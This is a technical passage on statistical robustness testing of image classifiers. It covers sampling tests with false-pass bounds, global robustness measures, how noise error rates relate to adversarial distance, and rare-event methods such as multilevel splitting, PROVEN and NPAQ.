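A search returns a radius with p ≥ ε only if the test at that radius gave a false pass. If the search runs at most k tests, each on fresh draws, the probability of this is at most kβ. With k = 12 and β = 0.001, that is 0.012. The bound holds even if p does not grow with the radius. (Huang and colleagues' published radii come from their faulty test, so at ε = 0.01 the 0.012 applies to the looser limit of 2.2%.)

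The real probability is usually much lower, because most of the tested radii are far from the boundary. A region with p = 1.1% passes the 11,036-draw test about once in 40,000 runs. In the car example, p rises from 1% to 1.1% within about 0.2 grey levels, so only the last two or three tests have a realistic chance of a false pass.

A user who wants the error bound β to hold across all k tests can run each test at β/k. For 12 tests this is 0.000083, and the fixed-size test then needs about 14,000 draws instead of 11,000. Dividing α by 12 as well increases this to about 16,400, but that correction matters less because false rejections only make the returned radius too small. With Wald's sequential test, the stricter β adds about 36% to the average number of draws for a region with p = 0.005.

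Li and colleagues report their radii without this correction. Each of their tests has an error rate of 1%, and the maximum number of tests in a search is 22 to 32, depending on the task, so the guarantee for a returned radius is 68% to 78%. Splitting the 1% error budget across the maximum number of tests restored the 99% guarantee, took 1.49 to 1.54 times as many draws, and changed the radii by less than 1%. A typical search is shorter (one that ends near radius 6 takes 13 tests), but the user has to divide by the maximum because nobody knows the actual number until the search ends.

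The user can get the same protection with about 23,000 draws instead of 168,000. The user searches with small tests of perhaps 1,000 draws, picks a radius about 5% below the result, and runs one full test there on new draws. Only the full test has to meet β, because the search is used only to choose the radius. If the full test rejects the region, however, the user can't try again at a smaller radius without dividing β between the two attempts.

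Computer scientists study the same problem under the name "noisy binary search". In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) describe a row of coins sorted by their chance of heads, where the task is to find the point at which that chance crosses a target. They call one method naive: repeating each comparison until its error rate fits within its share of the total error budget. Two older algorithms avoid dividing the budget, but their constants are so large that the better one would outperform the naive method only with more than about 10 to the power 10¹¹ coins.

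Gretta and Price's algorithm keeps a probability for every possible crossing point, flips a coin near the middle of that distribution, and then updates the distribution. With a billion coins, the naive method used 2.3 times as many flips. A radius search has only about 4,000 steps, which is near the bottom of the range where they found an advantage. Their guarantee also requires the coins to be in order, and the bound kβ does not, so dividing β is the safer choice here.

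### Many test inputs

Testing m regions produces at most mβ false passes on average. For 10,000 images at a single radius and β = 0.001, that is at most ten. If the user runs an uncorrected 12-test search on each image, up to 120 of the returned radii could be too large on average.

False passes matter most when few regions are good, because they then make up a larger share of all passes. This table shows how much a stricter β helps, assuming 10,000 regions with p = 0.01 for every bad region and p = 0.005 for every good one.

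| Bad regions | Wrong share of passes at β = 0.001 | Wrong share of passes at β = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| 9,000 | 0.9% | 0.00009% |
| 9,900 | 9% | 0.001% |
| 9,990 | 50% | 0.01% |

On a robustness curve, the share of bad regions usually rises with the radius, so passes at the largest radii are the least trustworthy. Users rarely know how many regions are bad, but they can compare mβ with the number of passes. If mβ is 10 and 500 of 10,000 regions pass, about ten of those passes, or 2%, could be wrong. If only 12 pass, most of them could be wrong.

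The stricter setting in the last column, β = 10⁻⁷, is still practical. It keeps the probability of even one false pass among 10,000 regions at or below 0.001, and each test takes about 21,600 draws, roughly twice as many as before. Full searches with 12 tests per image would need about 24,300 draws per test.

These averages hold even if the errors are not independent. For example, reusing one random seed for every image can give all the images the same noise patterns. The expected number of false passes stays the same, but they may cluster, with none in most experiments and many in a few.

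### From tested regions to all inputs

A test set is a sample, so the same statistics can support a claim about untested inputs. Suppose a user draws 688 images at random, tests the region around each at one fixed radius, and all of them pass. By the zero-failure rule, the user can be 99.9% confident that the test would pass more than 99% of regions from the same source. After allowing for false passes, the user can still conclude that more than 98.99% of the regions have p below 0.01. The procedure takes about 7.6 million draws, or 43 minutes at the speed of Huang and colleagues' ResNet18 runs.

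The result is 99.9% confidence that, for more than 99% of images, at most 1% of noisy copies fail. Mu and Lim criticise this stacking of three probabilities in *Get Global Guarantees*. They also point out that a developer can improve a network's score by tolerating a higher proportion of failures.

They propose a single number instead, called tower robustness. It is the probability that the network correctly labels a random perturbation of a random input:

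$$\text{TR} = \Pr\big(F(X') = Y\big) = 1 - \text{average of } p \text{ over all inputs},$$

where X′ is the perturbed input and Y is the correct label. The name comes from the tower law, which says that averaging within each region and then across regions gives the overall average.

Mu and Lim compute bounds on this number from region tests. If a share s of regions passes at tolerated proportion ε, and both error rates are β, then

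$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{s-\beta}{1+\beta} < \text{TR} < 1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon s}{1-\beta}.$$

With s = 0.95 and the settings of the running example, the bounds are 93.9% and 99.95%. The lower bound is valid despite a sign error in its derivation. The correct denominator is 1 − β, so the printed bound is only slightly lower than it needs to be. The upper bound requires a test that almost never rejects a region with p below ε, and no test with a limited number of samples can guarantee that when p is just below ε.

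Their default settings of ε = β = 0.1 make the lower bound very loose. It would be only 73.6% even if every region passed. The best result they report for CIFAR-10, above 90.6%, must therefore come from stricter settings. That result is for a network trained with CVaR, which focuses on the worst of the random perturbations.

Estimating the average takes far fewer runs of the network than computing these bounds. A user can take 10,000 random images, add one random perturbation to each and count the errors. The images must be different, because 100 noisy copies of one image are not 100 independent draws from the data. With 500 errors, a 95% confidence interval for tower robustness runs from about 94.6% to 95.4%, after 10,000 runs instead of 110 million. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models*, a 2023 workshop paper, also bounds this probability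 by sampling.

Region tests make more sense as an addition to worst-case verification. Mu and Lim show that the share of images a verifier proves safe is already a lower bound on tower robustness. The user can then run the sampling test only on the images the verifier could not settle.

The single number is easier to read, but it doesn't show where the failures are. For example, two networks can both have a tower robustness of 99.5% when one mislabels 0.5% of the noisy copies of every image and the other mislabels half of the copies of one image in a hundred and none of the rest. Every region of the first network has p below 1%, while 1% of the second network's regions have p = 50%. In general, a tower robustness of 99.5% guarantees only that at most half of the regions have p ≥ 1%.

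Averaging over one class at a time avoids some of this. Levy and Perl describe gRoMA, a tool that draws random inputs from one output class, scores the robustness of each and averages the scores. Under Hoeffding's inequality, getting within one percentage point of the true average at 99% confidence would take about 26,500 inputs per class. MNIST has only about 1,000 test images per digit, which gives a margin of about five points.

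### Probably approximately global robustness

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) ask in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* how far most inputs are from their nearest adversarial example. Their answer depends on the network's confidence, the score between 0 and 1 that it gives its chosen label.

1. Draw many inputs from the data distribution.
2. For each input, record the confidence and the distance to the nearest adversarial example, as measured by a separate local robustness test.
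3. For each confidence level c, find the smallest distance among the sampled inputs with confidence c or higher. Call it M(c).

The guarantee is that only a small share of inputs with confidence at least c have a measured distance below M(c). It holds simultaneously for every c that enough inputs reach.

The proof uses an ε-net, here called a γ-net because ε already denotes the tolerated proportion. A γ-net is a sample that contains at least one point from every set of probability at least γ in a given family. Here, each set contains the inputs with confidence above one value and distance below another. If a γ-net contains no point from one of these sets, that set's probability is below γ. Dividing γ by the minimum share of inputs that must reach the confidence level gives a bound on the set's probability among confident inputs.

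The required sample size does not depend on the number of pixels or classes, because the proof uses only two numbers per input. With γ = 0.0001, a minimum share of 1% and an overall error probability of 1%, the method needs 989,534 inputs and guarantees a share below 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. For one confidence level and one distance chosen in advance, about 53,000 inputs without a counterexample would give the same bound on the joint probability. The additional inputs are needed because the guarantee covers all confidence levels and distances.

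The meaning of the guarantee depends on the local test. A verifier gives a worst-case guarantee for most of the confident inputs. An attack such as PGD, which follows the network's gradients, gives only a bound on how often that attack would succeed at a distance below M(c), and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

The method also needs independent draws from the real data distribution, and few users have a million spare images. Blohm and colleagues generated their samples by adding Gaussian noise to validation images. They prove that a guarantee still holds if the sampled distribution differs slightly from the real one, but it weakens quickly. If the probabilities of some events differ by up to 0.001, the 1% bound rises to 12%, and at 0.005 it exceeds 100%. Noisy copies of a few thousand images probably differ from new images by far more than that.

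The evidence that the method works in their setting is therefore empirical. They ran it 230 times on 40 networks and checked the results on unseen test images. In 211 runs, the observed share of violations stayed within the guaranteed limit at every confidence level. Each run with PGD on the largest network, which has about 9.5 million parameters, took around five hours after adversarial training.

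A radius search based on random sampling could also serve as the local test. At the looser settings that Blohm and colleagues used with a verifier, the method needs 31,635 inputs to guarantee a share below 5%. With 23,000 draws per search, searching all of them would take about 730 million draws, or three days at the ResNet18 speed. The claim would then be that fewer than 5% of new searches on sufficiently confident inputs would return a radius below M(c).

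## What a pass says about an attacker

An attacker looks for the nearest misclassified input, and a pass is weak evidence about how near that input is. For the lamp classifier, which takes just one number as input, the nearest error is 10 units away and p stays below 0.01 only up to a radius of about 10.2. For a network that reads a CIFAR-10 photograph, with 3,072 pixel values, p can stay below 0.01 at 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

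### A flat boundary in many dimensions

Suppose all the misclassified inputs lie beyond a flat boundary at distance d from x\*, and the sampler draws uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius r in n dimensions. A draw fails only if it moves at least d towards the boundary. The squared length of a draw is close to r², and on average each of the n directions gets an equal share of it. The movement towards the boundary therefore has a standard deviation of about r/√n. For large n it is nearly normal, so

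$$p \approx 1-\Phi\left(\frac{d\sqrt n}{r}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For p = 0.01, the fraction in brackets must be 2.33, which gives r = d√n/2.33. This table shows the radius at which p reaches ε, as a multiple of d.

| Input | n | ε = 0.01 | ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 784 | 12 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 24 | 9.2 |
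| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 167 | 65 |

In the running example, the test passes a CIFAR-10 region 99.9% of the time at 21.5 times d, where p is 0.005.

Lowering ε is a poor way to guard against attackers. Making it ten million times smaller only reduces the multiple for CIFAR-10 from 24 to 9. At twice the distance to the nearest error, p is about 10⁻¹⁹⁴ (from the exact volume, since the normal approximation fails that far out), so no sampler would find a failure there. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) likewise concludes that, for its own models, the number of random draws needed to expect one failure grows exponentially with the dimension, even around a highly vulnerable input. The effect depends on a margin between typical inputs and the boundary. If d shrinks in proportion to r/√n, the fraction in the formula stays constant and so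 does p.

### Why random draws miss

Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so with 3,072 dimensions, half of the draws have a length above 0.9997r. But almost all of that length is in harmless directions. At r = 24d, a typical draw moves only about 0.4d towards or away from the boundary, and 99% of the draws point more than 87° away from the shortest route to it.

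As a simple example of the same effect, suppose a network adds up all 3,072 pixel values and changes its label when the total moves far enough. An attacker who raises every pixel by one grey level raises the total by 3,072. If each pixel instead goes up or down by one level at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about 55, the square root of 3,072.

In an ℓ∞ ball, the multiple depends on how many pixels influence the label. If all 3,072 matter equally, p reaches 0.01 at about 41 times the distance to the nearest error. If only one pixel matters, the multiple is 1.02, as it was for the lamp. This helps explain the ninefold gap on CIFAR-10 between ERAN's radii and those from Huang and colleagues' sampling test. A flat boundary allows a multiple of up to 34 at the corrected limit of 0.24%, so the gap would not be surprising even if ERAN's radii were exact.

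### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Real decision boundaries are curved, so the formula needs support from theory and experiment. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derives the √n factor for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend it to boundaries with small curvature. They show that an input moved in a random direction must travel about √n times the distance to the nearest error before its label changes.

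Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can choose freely among combinations of m random directions, and who needs a perturbation of about √(n/m) times the minimum. With m equal to 1% of n, or about 31 directions for a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is only 10, so the attacker could succeed well inside a region that passes at 24d. As a demonstration, they built a perturbation from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which changed a network's label without visibly changing the photograph.

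Their measurements on LeNet, VGG-F and VGG-19 agreed with the √(n/m) rule to within 10% on average, for values of m down to n/100. The support is weaker for a single random direction, where the theorem requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be more than 5n times d, or over 750,000 times d for an ImageNet photograph. Their rough curvature estimates meet the theorem's condition for m around n/1,000, which is about 150 directions rather than one.

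*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) covers the noise that these robustness tests use. It assumes that, near the point on the decision boundary closest to each image, the boundary fits between two parallel flat surfaces.

The same geometry can be used in reverse, to estimate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. If a share μ of the noisy copies are wrong and the boundary is flat, then

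$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

This is the earlier formula with σ in place of r/√n. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is at distance 5.54 from the original, while the nearest error is at distance 0.23.

To check this on real networks, Ford and colleagues took each test image, found the noise level at which 1% of its noisy copies were misclassified, and used the attack PGD to look for the nearest error. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results were close to the flat-boundary line. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. Each plotted point is a median over 50 images, so the agreement shows a trend and does not mean that the formula is accurate for a single image.

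The formula's estimate can be far off, as an example with a photograph of a panda shows. When noise with a typical length of 31 was added to copies of the photograph, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle". The formula estimates that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

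For any decision boundary, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a share μ < 1/2 of noisy copies are wrong, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With μ = 1%, that distance is 2.33σ. A high error rate in noise is therefore proof that small adversarial perturbations exist, although they start from noisy copies and not from the original image.

There is no matching result for low error rates. If the network mislabels one image that differs from x\* by a single grey level, p is practically zero and the region passes at any ε a sampler can test. Conversely, if every error lies in the outer 1% of the radius, no attack succeeds closer in, yet in 3,072 dimensions p can be almost 100%. Without an assumption about the boundary's shape, p does not determine the distance to the nearest error.

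### Does the passing radius predict attacks?

If every boundary were flat, the largest passing radius would be a fixed multiple of d, and it would rank images perfectly by how hard they are to attack. To test this, Baluta and colleagues compared the largest passing radius, at a threshold of 0.001, with the smallest perturbation that each of two gradient-based attacks found, using 25 images for each of their 38 networks. The average correlation was 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for C&W, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

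Those averages mostly reflect the 33 of 38 networks that classify MNIST digits. For the five ImageNet networks, the averages are 0.72 and 0.65. Three of the C&W correlations aren't significant at the 1% level, although the paper describes every correlation as significant at that level. With 25 images, this requires a correlation of about 0.505 or more. The lowest C&W value, 0.39, isn't significant even at the 5% level.

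Li and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 with up to 100 images for each of 24 tasks. They used a threshold of 1% and an attack designed for compiled networks. The average correlation was about 0.55. The table shows some of their results under the two compilers.

| Network | Data | TorchInductor | TensorRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.88 | 0.83 |
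| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| DeiT-Small | ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The two studies agree on digits but not on ImageNet. Both include a ResNet-50, for which Baluta and colleagues report correlations of 0.79 with PGD and 0.69 with C&W. Small samples can't explain the difference, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The interval for their 0.79, from 25 images, is 0.58 to 0.90, and the interval for the other study's 0.05, from 100 images, ends at 0.24.

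Large images can't be the whole explanation either, since DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, has a correlation of 0.77 on the same data. A few extreme images probably don't explain the near-zero correlation for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, because the rank correlation is also about zero. They do seem to lower the linear correlation for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which is 0.32, compared with a rank correlation of 0.69. Li and colleagues clipped pixel values in the attack but not in the sampler. When they clipped both, the correlation fell only from 0.71 to 0.70 in one task and from 0.93 to 0.86 in another, although neither task used ImageNet.

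The attack is the most likely cause. On vision transformers, its original version returned nearly the same distance for every image. Li and colleagues replaced it, and the rank correlations rose by 0.27 on average. The DeiT-Small results use the new attack, while the ResNet results still use the old one. The old attack is also sensitive to compiler settings. When the compiler used different low-level routines, the attack's success rate fell from 71% to 31% in one task and from 84% to 21% in another, while the passing radius changed by at most one search step on all 20 images checked.

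Another of their experiments shows directly that the attack can miss the nearest error. They allowed only nine corner pixels of a digit image to change. On 57% of the images under one compiler and 64% under the other, the passing radius was smaller than the perturbation the attack had found. This would be impossible if the attack had found the nearest error, though Li and colleagues call it expected. The radius search stops only when a slightly larger region does not pass, which requires at least one misclassified draw. So random sampling had found an error closer than the attack's, except in cases within the search's resolution of 0.1.

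This explanation is incomplete, because the old attack gave high correlations for ResNets on smaller images. The choice of images may also contribute, because Li and colleagues kept only images on which the attack succeeded. If the attack succeeds only when an error is close, the remaining distances are too similar to correlate with anything. Running PGD, C&W and the newer attack on the same ImageNet images and ResNets would settle much of the dispute. Until then, the passing radius is a reasonable guide to which digits are easy to attack, but an uncertain one for ImageNet photographs.

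Even a perfect correlation between the passing radius and the attack distance would not reveal the attack distance itself. In Li and colleagues' tests of quantized networks, which store numbers at lower precision, the passing radius rose by 3.8 to 6.5 units for each unit of attack distance. An engineer who treated the passing radius as a safe distance would overestimate the safe distance several times over.

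### Comparing two networks

Baluta and colleagues suggest using the passing radius to compare the robustness of different networks, because it doesn't depend on any particular attack. But they computed each of their correlations across images within one network. Comparing networks also requires the ratio of the passing radius to d to be similar across networks, and training can change that ratio.

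*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, a benchmark of 229 networks trained on seven datasets. Some were trained on random noise, and others on examples generated by an attack, which is called adversarial training. The table shows a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 after five kinds of training. The values of p are sampling estimates for uniform ℓ∞ noise of radius 0.03 on the 0–1 pixel scale. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. The last column is the clean accuracy multiplied by the column before it.

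| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | p ≤ 1%, correctly classified images | Correct and p ≤ 1%, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 44.77% | 98.14% | 85.9% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 84.8% |

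The first two rows are the clearest evidence against treating a pass as protection from attacks. Around 90% to 95% of the correctly classified images have p of at most 1%, yet AutoAttack fools the network on every image. This is unsurprising if the decision boundary is flat. If all pixels also matter equally, p is below 1% at radius 0.03 as long as the nearest error is more than about 0.0007 away. To survive every attack at that radius, the nearest error would have to be 41 times farther away.

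Adversarial training, by contrast, improves both measures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it generally also makes a network robust to random noise, but that training against random noise does not generally make a network robust to adversarial attacks. They cautiously suggest that separate training methods targeting p may be largely unnecessary in practice. The improvement in both measures fits the flat-boundary formula, in which a larger d lowers p at every radius.

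"For free" overstates the result, because they measure p only around images that the network classifies correctly. The PGD-trained network misclassifies 16% of clean images, compared with 6% for the noise-trained network. The last column counts over all test images, and there noise training gives the most images that are both classified correctly and have p within 1%. At radius 0.12, which is four times larger, the order reverses. The PGD-trained network labels at least 79.5% of all noisy copies correctly, while the network trained on uniform noise labels at most 72.2% correctly. Training on Gaussian noise does about as well as PGD at that radius, with at least 79.6%, and has a clean accuracy of 93.32%.

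The advantage also depends on the kind of disturbance. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and changes in contrast. On the most severe contrast change, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 55% accurate, compared with about 86% for the ordinary one. Showing that p is low in fog therefore requires testing with fog.

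### Which claims a pass can support

A pass is direct evidence about random disturbances like those the sampler draws. It also allows a fair comparison of two networks under the same disturbance, if the user tests both on the same images and counts the ones they misclassify.

A rejection is more informative than a pass about whether a network resists attacks. Ford and colleagues measured accuracy in Gaussian noise for six ImageNet defences that later research had shown to be ineffective. The defences had only hidden the gradients that attacks follow. None of them improved accuracy in noise, so a simple noise test would have raised doubts about all six. The test can be wrong, because one adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks better without doing better in noise.

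A pass cannot support a security claim, even against an attacker who knows nothing about the network. If p is 0.9%, someone who submits random noisy copies will need about 111 attempts on average to get a wrong label. A much smaller p would stop this guessing but not an attack that uses the network's gradients. Baluta and colleagues warn that the passing radius is not the distance to the nearest error, and Li and colleagues state that a "yes" does not imply worst-case robustness.

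Randomized smoothing is the exception where p does matter for security, because this defence labels an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it. Suppose 99% of the copies get the right label under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. An attacker who shifts the input shifts all the copies with it. If the errors lie beyond a flat boundary, that boundary is 2.33σ away, and the wrong label gains a majority only when the shift exceeds that distance. For an ordinary network the flat boundary was only an assumption, but here it is the worst case, so any shift smaller than 2.33σ is guaranteed to leave the label unchanged.

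Baluta and colleagues therefore recommend smoothing the network with the smaller p, even if its nearest error is closer. They illustrate this with two classifiers. The first has no errors close to the input but mislabels most of the region, so the vote is wrong. The second has an error nearby but labels most of the region correctly, so the vote is right. By the same reasoning, a noise-trained network that fails completely under AutoAttack could still be a good base for smoothing. The user has to measure p with the same noise that the vote will use, and has to deploy the vote rather than the base network alone, which the guarantee does not cover.

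## When the tolerated proportion is too small for plain sampling

Plain sampling needs about 6.9/ε draws to pass a region at β = 0.001, even if none of them fails. This is the sample size of the zero-failure test, and checking the results as they arrive doesn't reduce it. The times in this table assume 0.003 seconds per draw, the speed that Baluta and colleagues report for large ImageNet networks.

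| ε | Draws without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 688 | 2 seconds |
| 10⁻⁴ | 69,000 | 3.5 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 million | 5.8 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 billion | 240 days |

The work is easy to divide, so 240 graphics cards could finish the last row in a day, but only for one region. A test that must also reliably pass regions with p = ε/2 would need 16 times as many draws.

Other methods need fewer runs because they use more than the network's labels. Some use its class scores, some use its weights, and some assume that the scores follow a known distribution.

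### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. It needs a measure of how close an input is to failing, such as the highest wrong-label score minus the correct-label score. The input fails when this difference reaches 0. If one draw in ten exceeds a first level, one in ten of those exceeds a second, higher level, and so on up to a ninth level of 0, then the failure probability p is 0.1⁹, or 10⁻⁹.

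Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, apply the method as follows:

1. Draw N inputs from the region and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that the top 10% of the inputs reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Make M small random changes to each copy, undoing any change that takes it out of the region or below the level.
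5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the shares that survived each stage.

With their usual settings, N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, each stage runs the network ten million times. Reaching p = 10⁻⁹ takes about 90 million runs, or three days at the speed above. In a region with no failures, the level would never reach 0, so the program stops and returns 0 once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

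Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts collisions between cars. Formal verification had shown that 172 of the properties could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds, whereas plain sampling with ten billion draws missed the eight rarest. On the largest network they tried, with about two million parameters, splitting's estimates agreed with those from plain sampling at radii where failures were common enough to check.

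Estimating very small values of p can also reveal changes that a pass/fail test would miss. When Webb and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist perturbations of radius 0.1, p also fell at radius 0.2, but at radius 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 rounds of training.

The method gives no error rate for its estimate of p, and the estimate is unbiased only if the random changes in step 4 produce properly mixed samples. In the experiments, rarer failures and larger images needed more changes per copy.

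### Splitting with a false pass rate

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a yes/no test. At each step, the algorithm replaces only the lowest-scoring of its N inputs with a randomly altered copy of another. The copy must score higher than the input it replaces. If the lowest score is positive, all N inputs are failures and the algorithm rejects the region. If this hasn't happened after m steps, the region passes.

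Each step shrinks the remaining part of the region by a factor of about 1 − 1/N. If every replacement is an independent draw from that remaining part, the number of steps before a rejection follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), so

$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \Pr\big(\text{Poisson}(N\ln(1/p)) \ge m\big).$$

With N = 2 and p = 10⁻⁹, the mean is 41.4. Setting m = 64 lowers the chance of a pass to 0.0007, which is within β = 0.001. Tit and colleagues typically use about 50 runs of the network for each replacement, so the test takes about 3,200 runs, or ten seconds instead of the 240 days needed for plain sampling. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. At the same β, lowering ε from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ raises m from 69 to 177.

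With only two inputs, however, the test rejects many regions where p is far below the tolerated proportion. A region passes 99.9% of the time only when p is below about 10⁻²⁰, so the test's indifference zone covers eleven orders of magnitude. Narrowing the zone to a factor of two takes about 1,700 inputs and 1.8 million runs, which take an hour and a half. Plain sampling would need more than ten years for the same guarantees.

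The more serious limitation is the assumption that replacements are independent. Tit and colleagues prove that their formulas become exact as the number of random changes per replacement grows, but the proof doesn't establish how many changes a particular network needs. Suppose one input in a million fails, and the failures all lie in one small, isolated pocket. Elsewhere, the scores rise towards a broad peak just below 0. Small changes will move the inputs up the broad peak and leave them there, and the test will pass a region whose p is a thousand times the limit. Plain sampling would find the pocket after about a million draws.

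A user can compare the test with plain sampling at a larger radius, where failures are common. Agreement there is encouraging but doesn't rule out a small region of failures that the test missed at the smaller radius. A later paper, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), uses the network's gradients to make the estimate more efficient, which requires access to the weights.

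### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, under which failures are common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure by its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and all failures lie beyond a flat boundary six standard deviations away, so that p is about 10⁻⁹. If the sampler centres its noise on the nearest point of the boundary, half of the draws fail, and 1,000 draws give p to within about 8%.

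If there is a second boundary at the same distance on the opposite side, the true p is twice as large. The shifted sampler will practically never reach that side, so its estimate will still be 10⁻⁹, with a small apparent error. To avoid this, the user has to find the most likely failure point in each direction that matters. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes the number of such points as "huge" for a digit network with only two layers of 20 neurons.

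Mangal and colleagues propose a safer way to choose where to sample. They define a failure as a pair of nearby inputs whose outputs differ too much. Their algorithm first uses abstract interpretation, which analyses whole sets of inputs at once, to find polyhedra that together contain every possible failure. It then samples inside each polyhedron and compares the weighted sum of the results with ε.

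This can greatly reduce the number of draws without missing any failures. If the polyhedra together have a probability of 10⁻⁷, then p is below 10⁻⁹ exactly when fewer than 1% of the inputs inside them fail. The 11,036-draw test from the running example can decide that, provided the user can draw from the polyhedra and knows their total probability.

Mangal and colleagues' algorithm compares a point estimate directly with ε, so it has no stated error rate, although a binomial test inside the polyhedra would supply one. They published no experiments. The method also saves few samples if the analysis is too coarse to exclude most of the region, which is likely for large networks.

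### PROVEN: bounding p with a linear function

PROVEN uses the network's weights instead of sampling. Let g(x) be the score of the correct label minus the score of one wrong label. Worst-case verifiers can compute a linear function A·x + d that never exceeds g(x) in the region. Wherever this function is positive, the wrong label cannot outscore the correct one. The probability that the function is zero or negative is therefore an upper bound on the probability that the wrong label outscores the correct one.

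Weng and colleagues give a simple formula for noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, symmetric, and at most r in size. If the linear function has the value μ > 0 at the original image, then

$$\Pr(\text{this wrong label wins}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2r^2\lVert A\rVert_2^2}\right).$$

For a digit image, if all 784 coefficients in A equal 1, a worst-case proof requires μ to be above 784r. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁹ requires a μ of only about 180r, because random changes mostly cancel. With ten classes, the user must add the bounds for the nine wrong labels.

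The guarantee is deterministic, so it has no false pass rate. The 99.99% that Weng and colleagues call a "confidence" is a lower bound on the share of inputs for which the correct label scores higher than the chosen wrong one. Making ε smaller adds no computation, but the linear function is a poor approximation for deep networks. The table shows the average certified ℓ∞ radius over ten images, using the best of the paper's bounding techniques for these networks.

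| Network | Worst-case radius | Radius at 99.99% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 11% |

If pixel values span a range of 1, the last radius is about half a grey level.

Weng and colleagues' results for Gaussian noise are less well supported. The linear bound holds only inside the region, so they limit each pixel's standard deviation to a third of the radius, which keeps a single pixel within the radius 99.7% of the time. But if all 784 pixels vary independently at that limit, only about 12% of the noisy images have every pixel within the radius, and the proof doesn't cover the rest.

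### NPAQ: counting bad inputs with a logic solver

NPAQ counts the misclassified inputs of binarized networks, whose weights are +1 or −1 and whose neurons output one of two values. It translates the network and the definition of failure into a logical formula whose solutions are the misclassified inputs. Exact counting is intractable, so NPAQ estimates the count with random hashing, which divides the solutions into groups of roughly equal size. If hashing creates 16,384 groups and a logic solver finds 61 solutions in one of them, the estimate is 61 × 16,384, or about a million.

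The estimate is within a chosen factor of the true count, except with a chosen probability of error. Baluta and colleagues report that the running time does not depend on the true count, so a p of 10⁻⁹ is no harder to estimate than a p of 10⁻². Plain sampling can't give such a guarantee efficiently, but NPAQ can because its solver searches for bad inputs instead of drawing inputs at random. That search can still take exponential time.

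Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. It solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each. In one application, two defences based on adversarial training left the networks less robust than the undefended versions. NPAQ couldn't handle any of the 38 networks in the PROVERO experiments, which were too large and not binarized.

### BaB-prob and PV: dividing the problem into cases

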